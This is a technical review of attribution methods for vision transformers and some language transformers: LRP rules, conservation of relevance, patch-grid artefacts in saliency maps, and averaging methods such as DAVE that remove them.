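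AttnLRP scores highest on all three models, but most of its improvement over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule rather than from its rules for attention. On ViT-B/16, replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule raises CP-LRP's score by 3.53 points, from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance through the softmax as well adds 0.13. The γ-rule accounts for 96% of the total improvement on this model, 91% on ViT-L/16 and 96% on ViT-L/32. AttnLRP's lead of 0.13 over CP-LRP with the γ-rule is probably real, since the standard errors are 0.02. Its lead of 0.07 on ViT-L/32 is less certain, since both scores there have standard errors of 0.04. The comparison does not include AttnLRP with the ε-rule, which would show how much the attention rules contribute when the noise remains.

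The test removes single pixels, which may favour LRP because LRP scores single pixels while rollout scores whole patches. But finer resolution alone is not enough for a high score, since CP-LRP with the ε-rule also scores single pixels and does no better than gradient-weighted rollout on ViT-B/16.

The attention rules help more in some language models. Achtibat and colleagues tested models on questions about a text and measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, which routes each token to a few of several feed-forward networks, this share rose from 50% with CP-LRP to 96% with AttnLRP. New rules for attention accounted for 20 of the 46 percentage points. The rest came from rules for the routing and for feed-forward layers that multiply two signals, and a standard vision transformer has neither. For Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard layers,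 the share rose from 90% to 94%, which is consistent with the small gain on ViT-B/16.

### What the γ-rule changes

The ε-rule inherits noise from the gradient, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute this noise to gradient shattering in their appendix. In a deep network, gradients can vary so erratically that neighbouring pixels receive large scores of opposite sign.

The γ-rule limits how much a single neuron can amplify relevance. The earlier neuron, with contributions of 3 and −2.99, turned a relevance of 1 into 300 and −299. With γ = 0.05, the scores are 19.7 and −18.7. Leaving biases aside, the positive contributions to a neuron receive at most (1 + γ)/γ times its relevance, which is 21 times for γ = 0.05 and 5 times for γ = 0.25. When contributions cancel less, γ = 0.05 has little effect. Contributions of 3 and −2 still receive 2.74 and −1.74, so the rule keeps most of the negative evidence.

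It is unclear why language models have no visible noise of this kind. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that it has to do with text consisting of discrete units, but they did not test this.

They chose the settings by a search. For each type of layer, they tried the ε-rule, the γ-rule, the positive-only rule and a rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1. They kept the combination with the best results in the perturbation test:

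| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer that turns patches into tokens | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| Other linear layers outside attention | γ-rule, γ = 0.05 |
| Layers that produce queries, keys and values | ε-rule |
| Output layer of each attention block | ε-rule |

The same combination worked best on both ViT-L models, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different values. They chose it using the same kind of test they later used to rank the methods, which favours the tuned rules. They also tuned rollout, gradient-weighted rollout and some other competing methods, but each had only one or two settings. The comparison between the two γ versions is fairer because both used the same combination.

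A user without the computing time for such a search has no obvious way to choose γ. Choosing the γ that gives the cleanest map would be risky, because a large γ suppresses negative evidence as well as noise.

The softmax also adds noise. Achtibat and colleagues offer a positive-only version of the softmax rule, which takes longer to compute. In the two-patch example, this version gives the first matching score +0.11 instead of −0.22, although raising that score would still lower the output. When speed matters, they recommend leaving the softmax out, as CP-LRP does, and applying the γ-rule to the linear layers. They consider the difference in faithfulness minimal for standard vision transformers.

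### Must the scores add up?

Ali and colleagues chose their constants to preserve conservation in every layer. Achtibat and colleagues aim to do the same for products and normalisation, but not for the softmax, whose output is not zero when its inputs are zero. They count the bias as an additional neuron, so by their count no relevance is lost.

Arras and colleagues find that the softmax rule amounts to Gradient × Input for the softmax layer and does not conserve relevance between the layer's inputs and outputs. They consider this defensible because biases in linear layers absorb relevance too. Even with CP-LRP, the scores add up exactly to the output only if all the model's biases are zero. To check for errors in the code, they recommend setting the biases to zero and testing whether the scores add up to the output.

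Because CP-LRP strictly conserves relevance, its scores can be read as fractions of the output. In the two-patch example, they add up to the full 1.4, while the AttnLRP scores add up to 0.48. The bias absorbs the rest, and the amount it absorbs varies from head to head, so an AttnLRP score of 0.4 is not a fixed fraction of the output. However, AttnLRP also assigns relevance to individual query and key components, which researchers can inspect to trace why a head attended to a patch. CP-LRP always gives those components zero relevance and assigns it to the values instead, even when the choice of patch decided the prediction.

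Relevances can also add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, and a rule that splits relevance equally between the two terms of each multiplication. If the software computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three factors get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Both divisions conserve relevance and the function is the same, but the most relevant factor is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

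Treating the product as one operation with three factors would avoid the problem. The general form of the AttnLRP rule would then give each factor a relevance of 8. You et al. similarly suggest deriving one rule for a larger block of attention instead of a chain of rules for small steps.

They measured the effect on small images of handwritten digits. Two networks with attention but no softmax computed the same function and differed only in the order of their matrix products, so their AttnLRP maps should have had a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, which prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule distorts the maps of ViT-B/16.

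*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which changes how the software carries out LRP but does not introduce a new attention rule. DynamicLRP follows the graph of elementary operations that the training software records during the forward pass, and processes each operation once all the relevance from above has arrived. If an operation cannot yet assign relevance, it passes on a "promise", and operations processed later attach the steps needed to settle it. Users therefore do not have to write rules for every type of layer. However, the grouping of operations becomes more important. If the rules depend on the order of operations, two implementations of the same model could produce different maps.

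You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and measures the change in the output. They used BERT, a text transformer, on two sets of film reviews. The last two columns give the area between the perturbation curves, and higher is better throughout.

| Reviews | Correlation, CP-LRP | Correlation, AttnLRP | Perturbation, CP-LRP | Perturbation, AttnLRP |
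|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (SST) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Long (IMDB) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.36 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better in the perturbation test. On long reviews, the two methods correlate almost equally with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP does better in the perturbation test. Switching off the softmax rule in individual layers helped most in the middle and later layers.

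You et al. suspect that errors in the softmax rule come from the even attention a softmax produces when there is no evidence, and from the linear approximation. The approximation describes tiny changes in the matching scores and can miss the effect of completely removing a word, as in the two-patch example.

However, leave-one-out is a biased test of conservation. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting any one factor to zero lowers the result by 24, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72. A method that conserves relevance cannot reproduce these scores, because its own must add up to 24. You et al. also acknowledge that removing words can produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training, and they did not test vision transformers.

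### Changing the division between neurons

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the way the positive-only rule ignores the size of what cancels inside a neuron. One of their examples has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 1

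h₂ = −5x₁ + 6x₂ = 1

The output is h₁ + h₂ = 2. The positive-only rule passes all the relevance of h₁ to x₁ and all that of h₂ to x₂, so the two inputs receive equal relevance. But the absolute values of the contributions to h₂ sum to 11, compared with 3 for h₁. Vukadin and colleagues argue that x₂, which contributes +6, should therefore receive more relevance than x₁, which contributes +2.

If the hidden neurons use ReLU, removing x₁ raises the output from 2 to 6, while removing x₂ leaves it at 2. This supports ranking x₂ above x₁, but not giving x₂ a large positive score. The absLRP rule accounts for the absolute size of the contributions.

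An earlier method, Relative Attributing Propagation, already weighted positive and negative contributions by their relative size. It assigned too much relevance in total and corrected this by subtracting the same amount from every neuron with a nonzero score, which Vukadin and colleagues call arbitrary. They report an advantage for absLRP on a ViT-Base model and two convolutional networks. Part of the evidence comes from a measure they introduced in the same paper, so independent tests would be more convincing.

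### Relevance for position embeddings

An LRP pass that continues down to the pixels has to divide each token's relevance between the patch's content and the position embedding added to it. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier methods passed on the content's share and ignored the rest. They apply the ε-rule to the addition. If Eᵢ is the content of token i, Pᵢ its position embedding and zᵢ their sum, then for each component

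R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ)

If a content value of 3 and a position embedding of 1 are added, and their sum has a relevance of 4, the position embedding receives 1. Omitting this share would lose a quarter of the relevance, and Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring position embeddings violates conservation. The loss occurs only once relevance is passed back through the addition. Ali and colleagues measured conservation at the tokens that already contained the position embeddings, so their totals included this share.

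Many newer transformers use rotary position embeddings instead, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these, Bakish and colleagues derive the relevance of each rotation from that of the rotated query and key. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance, and so would give none to rotary positions.

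For the final map, PA-LRP adds up only the positive scores of each token's content and position, so a token with scores of 3 and −2 counts as 3 rather than 1. The map therefore no longer conserves relevance, although conservation was the reason for including position.

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with learned position embeddings at the input. The perturbation columns give the area under the curve for the predicted class, and all figures are percentages.

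| Model | Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 10.8 | 52.2 | 50.1 |
| Base | PA-LRP | 9.9 | 55.0 | 51.4 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 10.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Small | PA-LRP | 9.1 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 2.8 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | PA-LRP | 3.6 | 50.1 | 55.9 |

PA-LRP is better in negative perturbation and segmentation on every model. In positive perturbation, it is worse on the Tiny model and, when the test follows the true class, on the Base model. It seems better at identifying patches that don't matter than at finding the few that matter most. This fits the example maps, where the position scores spread over the whole object while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches.

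Some of PA-LRP's improvement may come from adding up only positive scores. On the language model LLaMA 2-7b, PA-LRP scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779 when words were added back in order of relevance. Without its separate positive sums for each layer, PA-LRP fell to 0.759. This result does not carry over directly to DeiT, which adds position information only once, but the image experiments include no comparable test.

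Bakish and colleagues suggest that position matters most for objects that usually appear in a certain setting, such as boats on water. But a patch's position embedding is the same in every image. When PA-LRP adds the embedding's relevance to the patch's score, the patch can look bright because the model relied on its location rather than its pixels. Showing the content and position scores as two separate maps would let the reader see which one made the patch bright.

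## Where block patterns and pixel grids come from

A map can show squares even when its underlying scores are sound. Two different mechanisms produce these squares, which people often call "patch artefacts". Rollout, GenAtt and LeGrad produce block patterns because they compute one score per patch and then enlarge the result to the size of the image. Input gradients and LRP passes that reach the pixels can produce pixel grids because they carry scores back through the patch projection to single pixels.

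### Blocks: one score for hundreds of pixels

A patch-level map of ViT-B/16 has 14×14 scores, and each has to fill 16×16 pixels. Copying each score into all 256 pixels gives a mosaic with hard edges. Bilinear interpolation softens the edges but keeps the blocks. If one patch in a row has a score of 1 and its neighbours have 0, the interpolated values rise from 0 to 1 over 16 pixels and fall back to 0 over the next 16. They pass 0.5 at the patch's borders, so the bright area still looks about as wide as the patch.

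Some models produce even larger blocks. Nishankar and colleagues found coarse squares in the Grad-CAM maps of Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, three transformers whose last feature map has only 7×7 cells. Grad-CAM computes one score per cell, and the software enlarges the result to 224×224 pixels, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels, the area of four ViT-B/16 patches. Block size therefore depends on the layer Grad-CAM uses.

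The borders of Swin's attention windows, which shift between layers, were another possible cause of the blocks. Nishankar and colleagues ruled this out by comparing Swin with PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which have no shifted windows. The maps from these two models show the same blocks or stronger ones. PVT-v2 is the better control because MaxViT computes part of its attention within local blocks. The edges of the blocks in the maps also coincide with the borders of the 7×7 cells. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the features differently, gives the same blocks because it uses the same feature map.

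Windows may still leave traces in other maps. In gradient maps of Swin, which have a score for every pixel, Nishankar and colleagues saw a finer texture aligned with the windows. They reported this as a visual impression and did not measure it.

### The grid: the same filters in every patch

A pixel grid can arise without any enlargement. Before the model adds the position embedding, the token of patch i is xᵢE, where xᵢ holds the patch's 768 numbers. Each column of E is a filter, a set of weights with which one component of the token reads the pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient of the class score y with respect to the token, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

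∂y/∂xᵢ = gᵢEᵀ

The pixel scores in each patch are a sum of the same 768 learned filters, weighted by the token gradient. Each pixel belongs to only one patch, so the patterns in neighbouring patches need not line up at the border.

*Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) points out that the patch projection is a convolution that moves by its full width at each step. More conventional convolutional layers move by less than their width, so neighbouring outputs share pixels and their gradients overlap.

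An invented one-dimensional example has two patches of four pixels each and a single filter, (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1). The class score is the sum of the two tokens, so the gradient for each token is 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The same hump appears twice, although the model treats both patches alike. The calculation doesn't use the image. In two dimensions, a filter like this would put a bright spot in the middle of each patch and dark lines along its borders.

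Gradient × Input multiplies the humps by the pixel values, which makes the picture visible but doesn't remove the humps. LRP has the same structure. When the ε-rule passes relevance through the patch projection, it uses the same filters but replaces the token gradient with each component's relevance divided by its value. The γ-rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for this layer, strengthens some contributions depending on the pixel values. The pattern then varies more with the picture but still breaks off at the patch border.

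The patch projection alone does not guarantee a grid. ViT-B/16 has as many filters as there are numbers in a patch, so unless some filters are redundant, a suitable token gradient could produce any pattern of pixels. In the example, adding a second filter (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) with the same token gradient would bring the total to 0.8 at every pixel, removing the grid. A grid appears only if the filters together give some positions in the patch more weight than others, or if many patches have a similar mixture of filters.

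The weight of each position can be computed from E alone. If the components of the token gradient were random, independent and of equal average size, the expected squared gradient at pixel p would be proportional to Σₖ Eₚₖ². Plotting this sum for each pixel in a patch would predict the average grid. The plot should be nearly flat for an untrained model, whose filters are random, so a clear hump would have to come from training.

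*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) maps how pixels influence the relation between a test image and a training image, and compares ViT-B/16 with two ResNets. The ViT-B/16 maps consistently showed patch structure, which the paper attributes to the separate backward step for each patch. It adds that the scores often look uniform within a patch once the colour channels are combined. This pattern differs from the hump. A larger token gradient makes a whole patch brighter than its neighbours, so even a map computed for single pixels can contain squares.

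Averaging the patches of the finished map pixel by pixel distinguishes the humps from the squares. Absolute values are taken first, and the average preferably covers many images. In the example, the result is the hump (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1). A block map that scores 5 in one patch and 1 in the next gives a flat average, (3, 3, 3, 3).

### What attention adds

*DAVE* attributes the grid to the patch embedding and to attention routing, the way attention distributes information among the tokens. It does not measure how much each contributes, but a model with a single attention layer shows what routing can do. Suppose the attention weights and the divisors of layer normalisation are constants, as in CP-LRP. The class score then depends on patch j only through the class token's attention to it, and the gradient of the patch's token is, up to a scale factor for each patch,

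gⱼ = Σₕ αₕⱼ uₕ

Here αₕⱼ is the class token's attention weight on patch j in head h. The vector uₕ depends on the head and the class but is the same for every patch, so after projection back to pixels, each patch shows a mixture of the same 12 small pictures, uₕEᵀ, one per head. If one head dominates, all patches show the same picture at different brightness. With twelve layers the mixtures can vary much more, so this calculation explains why a grid tends to appear but can't predict how strong the grid is in ViT-B/16.

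*DAVE* provides some evidence that the grid does not depend on the gradient of the softmax. It splits each layer's gradient into two terms, one that holds quantities such as attention weights constant and one that captures how these quantities change with the input. When *DAVE* drops the second term, grid-like patterns still appear in the example maps, so the first term is enough to produce them.

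### Measuring the grid

A pattern that repeats is easiest to detect in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) uses it to measure grids inside a model that generates new views of a scene:

GAS = 10 log₁₀(E_axis / E_diag)

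E_axis is the energy of medium and fine waves that run horizontally or vertically, and E_diag is the energy of comparable diagonal waves. A score of 0 means equal energy, and a score of 10 means ten times as much energy along the axes. Adding grids of increasing strength to 128 synthetic backgrounds raised the score steadily, while white noise changed it by less than 0.12.

In that model, separating appearance from spatial information reduced the grid in the appearance features, but the spatial features kept a strong one. Register tokens, which are meant to prevent outlier tokens, did not reduce the grid score when appearance and spatial information were mixed. The grid and the outliers therefore seem to be separate problems, at least in this model. These results describe internal features. The score would be less reliable on attribution maps, because door frames and horizons also put energy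 along the axes.

A more specific test is to vary the patch size, because a peak that moves with it can't come from the photographs. A pattern with a period of 16 pixels repeats 14 times across a 224-pixel image, so its energy lies at 14 cycles per image and multiples of 14. The first peak would move to 7 cycles with 32-pixel patches and to 28 with 8-pixel patches.

Broader measurements can miss such a peak. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient-based maps contain more fine detail than maps from methods that only query the model, and the results were consistent across a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Their summary averages the spectrum over all directions. At 14 cycles, this means averaging about 88 frequencies around a circle. The grid occupies only four of them, so averaging would heavily dilute its peak.

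Convolutional networks have a related artefact with a different cause. Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine detail in these networks' gradients to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient only to that value's position, leaving a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture alone can produce the effect.

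*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) measures such checkerboards by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a vision transformer's map, this would count the outline of the object as well as the grid. Counting only the jumps at patch borders wouldn't solve the problem, because in the one-dimensional example the gradient is 0.1 on both sides of the border and all the jumps lie inside the patches.

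### Do outputs depend on the patch borders?

Several recent studies suggest that the position of patch borders makes a difference to a model, which makes a grid in its maps less suspicious. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well simple probes could read the colours of a grid of cells from frozen image encoders with 16×16 patches. The image size stayed at 512×512, so changing the number of cells also changed how they lined up with the patches. Accuracy generally declined as the cells became smaller, but neighbouring grid sizes could give substantially different results. Cells that lay more fully inside one patch were easier to read than cells that crossed a patch border.

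Edges that coincide with patch borders can also be a disadvantage. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) explains that when a model has to count cells, such edges leave each patch with a uniform colour, so its token contains little direct evidence of an edge. *ResVision* (2026) moved a pattern from the centre of a token's region towards the region's border without changing the pattern's size or appearance, and the internal representation changed. Later processing preserved more of the pattern but remained sensitive to its alignment.

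In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested predictions for every pixel of real photographs. He moved the patch grid by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both, aligned the resulting predictions with the original image and averaged them with the unshifted one. On ADE20K, this raised the overlap with the labelled regions from 43.8% to 45.2% for a model built on DINOv2, and from 48.8% to 49.6% for one built on its successor, DINOv3. Averaging could change these scores only because the predictions differed between grid positions.

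The size of the gain does not directly measure the dependence, because each position of the grid samples the scene at different points, and the average may therefore also be sharper than any single prediction. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, averaging over four generic whole-pixel shifts gave a gain of 0.32 points, about half of the 0.63-point improvement. But generic shifts can also change where the patch borders fall, so this comparison does not cleanly separate the two effects.

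*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured worst-case classification accuracy on ImageNet under shifts of up to 6 pixels. A model designed to be less sensitive to shifts was consistently more accurate than ViT and Swin. Small shifts can therefore make ordinary transformers misclassify images, although cropping also changes what is visible at the edge of the image.

In an older experiment, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) kept the photograph in place and masked random squares of it, either aligned with the patches or slightly offset. The offset left the general trend unchanged but clearly lowered the accuracy of ViT-L, perhaps because offset masks damage more patches. If half of all patch-sized squares are masked at random, aligned masks leave half the patches intact. When the masks are offset in both directions, each patch overlaps four squares, and only one patch in 16 is left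 intact.

The evidence from models that answer questions about images is harder to interpret. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged the images or placed them on larger white canvases. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered about half of the questions wrongly with the original images. For 38.7% of all questions, it was wrong on the original image but right on at least one altered version. Because the model had many altered versions to try, some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses.

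Padding also changes the size of the input and the position of the picture. Schild and de Melo placed some pictures in the top left corner of the canvas, which preserves the patch borders in models that don't resize their input. This generally worked slightly worse than placing the picture in the centre, but it should have worked better if shifted borders were the main problem. Averaged over the canvas sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86.4% of its originally correct answers with the picture in the corner and 87.0% with it in the centre.

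### An error, or a true report?

The model's dependence on patch borders makes it plausible that the grid reflects the model, but doesn't prove it. In the one-dimensional example, the grid is entirely accurate, because a dot of brightness 1 adds 0.7 to the class score at pixel 2 and only 0.1 at pixel 4. A plain gradient, including any grid it shows, is always correct for very small changes to the pixels. It can mislead when someone uses it to predict the effect of larger changes, such as removing or moving a detail.

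A small change to the example produces this error. Let each patch have two token components, a from the filter (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) and b from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), and let the patch contribute √(a² + b²) to the class score. A dot of brightness 1 now adds 0.71 wherever it lies in the patch. With the dot at pixel 2, however, the gradient is about (0.20, 0.71, 0.71, 0.20), again a hump. A reader could wrongly conclude from this gradient that the dot would count for much less at the edge of the patch.

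Shifting the whole image can't reliably distinguish these cases. In the original example, any four neighbouring weights have the same sum, so a bar four pixels wide adds 1.6 wherever it lies, and the output stays constant even though the grid is true. A prediction may also change after a shift for a reason unrelated to the humps, because the tokens now combine with different position embeddings.

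Muzellec and colleagues provide indirect evidence that fine patterns in the gradient matter little for larger changes to the input. They removed high frequencies from the gradient and checked how well the rest predicted the model's output after the input changed. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient. But the filter removes all fine detail, and the grid is only part of that. Much of the error may also come from the model's non-linearity, which would hide a small increase in error caused by the filter.

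*DAVE* takes a middle position. It accepts that the grid contributes to the model's behaviour, but considers the grid of little use for explaining a single prediction because it looks much the same for every input. On this view, a good map should move with the object when the image shifts slightly, since the prediction hardly changes. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which part of an animal mattered. But if a thin whisker falls on a patch border and the model barely responds to it, the grid contains information about that particular image, and removing the grid would hide that information.

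Moving a small detail relative to the patch borders can show whether the grid reflects the model's behaviour or is an error of the explanation. An experimenter can shift the image so that an eye, for example, lies once in the middle of a patch and once across a border. At each position, they paint over the eye and record how far the class score drops. If the drop changes in the same way as the eye's score on the map, the grid reflects the model's behaviour. If the drop stays the same while the eye's score on the map changes, the grid is an error of the explanation. Comparing the drops rather than the class scores removes much of the shift's effect on the rest of the image. Repeating the test with many details and several shifts would show whether the result holds more generally.

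## Removing the grid: averaging over moved images, and changing how patches are formed

The pixel grid stays fixed to the patch borders, while an object can lie anywhere relative to them. If someone shifts an image by a few pixels, computes a map and shifts the map back, the object's scores should return to the same place, but the grid will not. Averaging many such maps should keep the object and smooth out the grid. *DAVE* (ICML 2026) builds an attribution method around this idea. The alternative is to change the model so that neighbouring patches overlap, which requires new training.

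### Splitting the derivative

Before any averaging, *DAVE* replaces the input gradient with something less noisy. It writes every layer as its input X multiplied by a factor that itself depends on X, plus a bias:

F(X) = L(X)·X + B

In an attention layer, L contains the attention weights. In layer normalisation, it contains one divided by the divisor. GELU also has this form, because it multiplies its input x by a gate φ(x) that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The product rule then splits the derivative of each layer into two terms:

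derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)·X

The first term is the transformation that the layer applies to its input. The second, which the method drops, describes how this transformation changes with the input. For GELU at x = 1, the terms are 0.84 and 0.24, which add up to the full gradient of 1.08.

The second term can be large even when it hardly matters for the output. For example, the invented gate 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x) always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so the output never differs from x by more than 1%. Near x = 1, however, the second term swings between about −10 and 10, and a tiny change in x can reverse its sign, which would appear as noise in a gradient map.

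In code, *DAVE* detaches the attention weights, normalisation divisors and gates, so that the backward pass treats them as constants. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the same scores as CP-LRP with the basic rule in every linear layer. Detaching the gates also supplies the activation-function rule that early CP-LRP implementations left out. For example, at x = 1, the constant gate gives GELU's input a relevance of 0.84 × 1, which equals GELU's output.

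This step can't remove the grid, because the scores still pass from the tokens to the pixels through the same filters in every patch. Like CP-LRP, it can also give a patch a high positive score even though removing the patch would raise the output. *DAVE* argues that the later averaging restores the stable part of the dependence on the input. But the average contains only first terms, computed for nearby images. If the attention weights hardly differ across those images, a patch with a misleading positive score keeps it.

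### Moving the image under the grid

Let W(X) be the product of all the layers' first terms, which gives one weight per pixel for the class being explained. The method averages these weights over random movements τ and random noise ε:

W̄(X) = mean of τ⁻¹(W(τ(X + ε)))

map = W̄(X) ⊙ X

For each sample, the method adds noise to the image, moves it, computes the weights and moves them back. It then averages the weights across samples and multiplies the result by the original image, pixel by pixel.

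The one-dimensional filter (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) illustrates the effect of shifting the image. The rows below give the weights of four neighbouring pixels after shifting the image by 0 to 3 pixels and shifting the weights back.

| Shift | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
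| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every pixel passes through every position in the patch, so the hump disappears completely, provided the token gradients do not change with the shift. If they were instead 2 at the original position and 1 at the other three, the averages would be 0.425, 0.575, 0.575 and 0.425. The middle pixels would then have 1.35 times the weight of the outer ones, down from 7 times originally.

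Random shifts are also less efficient than a complete set. In this example, four systematic shifts remove the grid completely. With 50 random shifts, the averages would typically differ from 0.4 by about 0.04, and this error would repeat in every patch as a faint grid.

The main text of *DAVE* describes rotations of up to 20° in either direction, which would not be enough to remove the grid by themselves. A 20° rotation moves a pixel halfway between the centre of the image and its right edge by 19 pixels vertically, more than a patch, but by only 3 horizontally. Pixels near the centre, where objects tend to be, hardly move at all. According to the appendix, the method also flips half of the samples horizontally, and it shifts them by up to a tenth of the image, about 22 pixels, in both directions. Anything shifted off one side of the image reappears on the other. Slides from the ICML presentation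 of *DAVE* also label this step "Rotations / Translations". The shifts probably account for much of the reduction in the grid, at least near the centre.

Adding noise does not move the picture relative to the patches, and in the linear example above it would leave the hump exactly as it was. *DAVE* calls the noise step a low-pass filter, but it smooths the weights across similar images, not across neighbouring pixels. Averaging over noisy copies can suppress erratic scores, but it keeps any pattern that is the same in every copy. This explains why the ViT-B/16 maps in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still showed patch structure after averaging over 20 noisy copies.

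*DAVE* proves that averaging preserves any part of the map that moves with the image and cannot enlarge the rest, but it does not prove that the grid shrinks. In a talk on *DAVE*, its co-author Siddhartha Gairola states the additional assumptions that the unwanted pattern stays fixed in space, the true attribution moves with the image, and the remaining noise varies much faster than the attribution.

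Multiplying by the image at the end can give the map sharp contours that are absent from the averaged weights. In the one-dimensional example, the averaged weight is 0.4 everywhere, so the final map is a fainter copy of the picture. The scores no longer add up to the class score, because the weights come from images other than the one they multiply. Gairola also lists the contributions of the model's biases as an open problem.

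### What the scores measure

*DAVE* compares its method with six others on four models. The main localisation measure is grid pointing. For this test, the researchers assembled 500 composites, each a 2×2 grid of ImageNet pictures from four different classes. The appendix defines the score for a class as the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, so a random map scores about 25%. The main text instead describes the measure as whether the map's highest point lies on the object. The ICML slides illustrate the test with a 2×2 grid, which supports the appendix's definition.

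Energy pointing is the energy-based pointing game on single images, here using bounding boxes and only positive scores. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Grid pointing: DAVE | Grid pointing: best rival | Energy pointing: DAVE | Energy pointing: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.19 | 58.40 (AttnLRP) | 78.60 | 80.82 (Transformer Attribution) |
| DeiT-B | 63.52 | 55.47 (Transformer Attribution) | 82.23 | 79.62 (Transformer Attribution) |
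| DeiT-III-B | 65.76 | 53.84 (AttnLRP) | 82.43 | 81.94 (Transformer Attribution) |
| DINO-B | 51.33 | 49.99 (Transformer Attribution) | 83.38 | 82.26 (LeGrad) |

DeiT and DeiT-III have nearly the same architecture as ViT-B but were trained differently. DINO was trained without labels, and a linear classifier was then trained on top of it.

The method has the best score in seven of the eight comparisons and trails only in energy pointing on ViT-B, by 2.22 points. Several of its leads are small, and the results have no standard errors. The largest lead, 11.92 points on DeiT-III-B, may be partly due to the value of AttnLRP's γ, because *DAVE* generally used the competing methods' default settings, which came from other models.

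The comparison doesn't show which step brings the improvement. Noise alone helped little with ordinary gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the image, scored 34.27 in grid pointing on ViT-B, against 32.67 for plain Gradient × Input. AttnLRP averaged over the same 50 moved images would have been a more informative baseline, because it would have shown how much any good map gains from the movement.

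Neither pointing measure detects the grid. If patch A of the one-dimensional example shows the right class and patch B another one, A has half of the attribution both before and after the averaging. A map can have strong humps in every patch and still get a perfect score if all its positive values lie in the right cell. The evidence that the method removes the grid is therefore limited to example maps. Averaging the patches of the finished maps, or measuring the peak at 14 cycles per image, would directly test whether the grid is gone.

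*DAVE* reports that its own maps give the flattest curves in a deletion test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. This shows that the model does not need the low-scoring pixels, but does not test whether the high-scoring ones matter.

Each map takes 50 forward and backward passes, whereas Gradient × Input takes one. The scores in the tests stopped improving after 50 samples, although the maps continued to change slightly up to about 100.

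### Shifting the grid systematically

Ercan's Phase Marginalization uses shifts of half a patch instead of random movements, which gives a fixed set of grid positions, normally four. It pads the image with its own reflection to make room for each shift, runs the whole model once per position and averages the class scores at each pixel. The model needs no new training.

The gain in segmentation overlap on Cityscapes levels off quickly, while the time grows in proportion to the number of runs:

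| Grid positions | Overlap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.90% | 21 ms |
| 2 | 53.22% | 44 ms |
| 4 | 53.53% | 88 ms |
| 8 | 53.53% | 176 ms |
| 16 | 53.58% | 347 ms |

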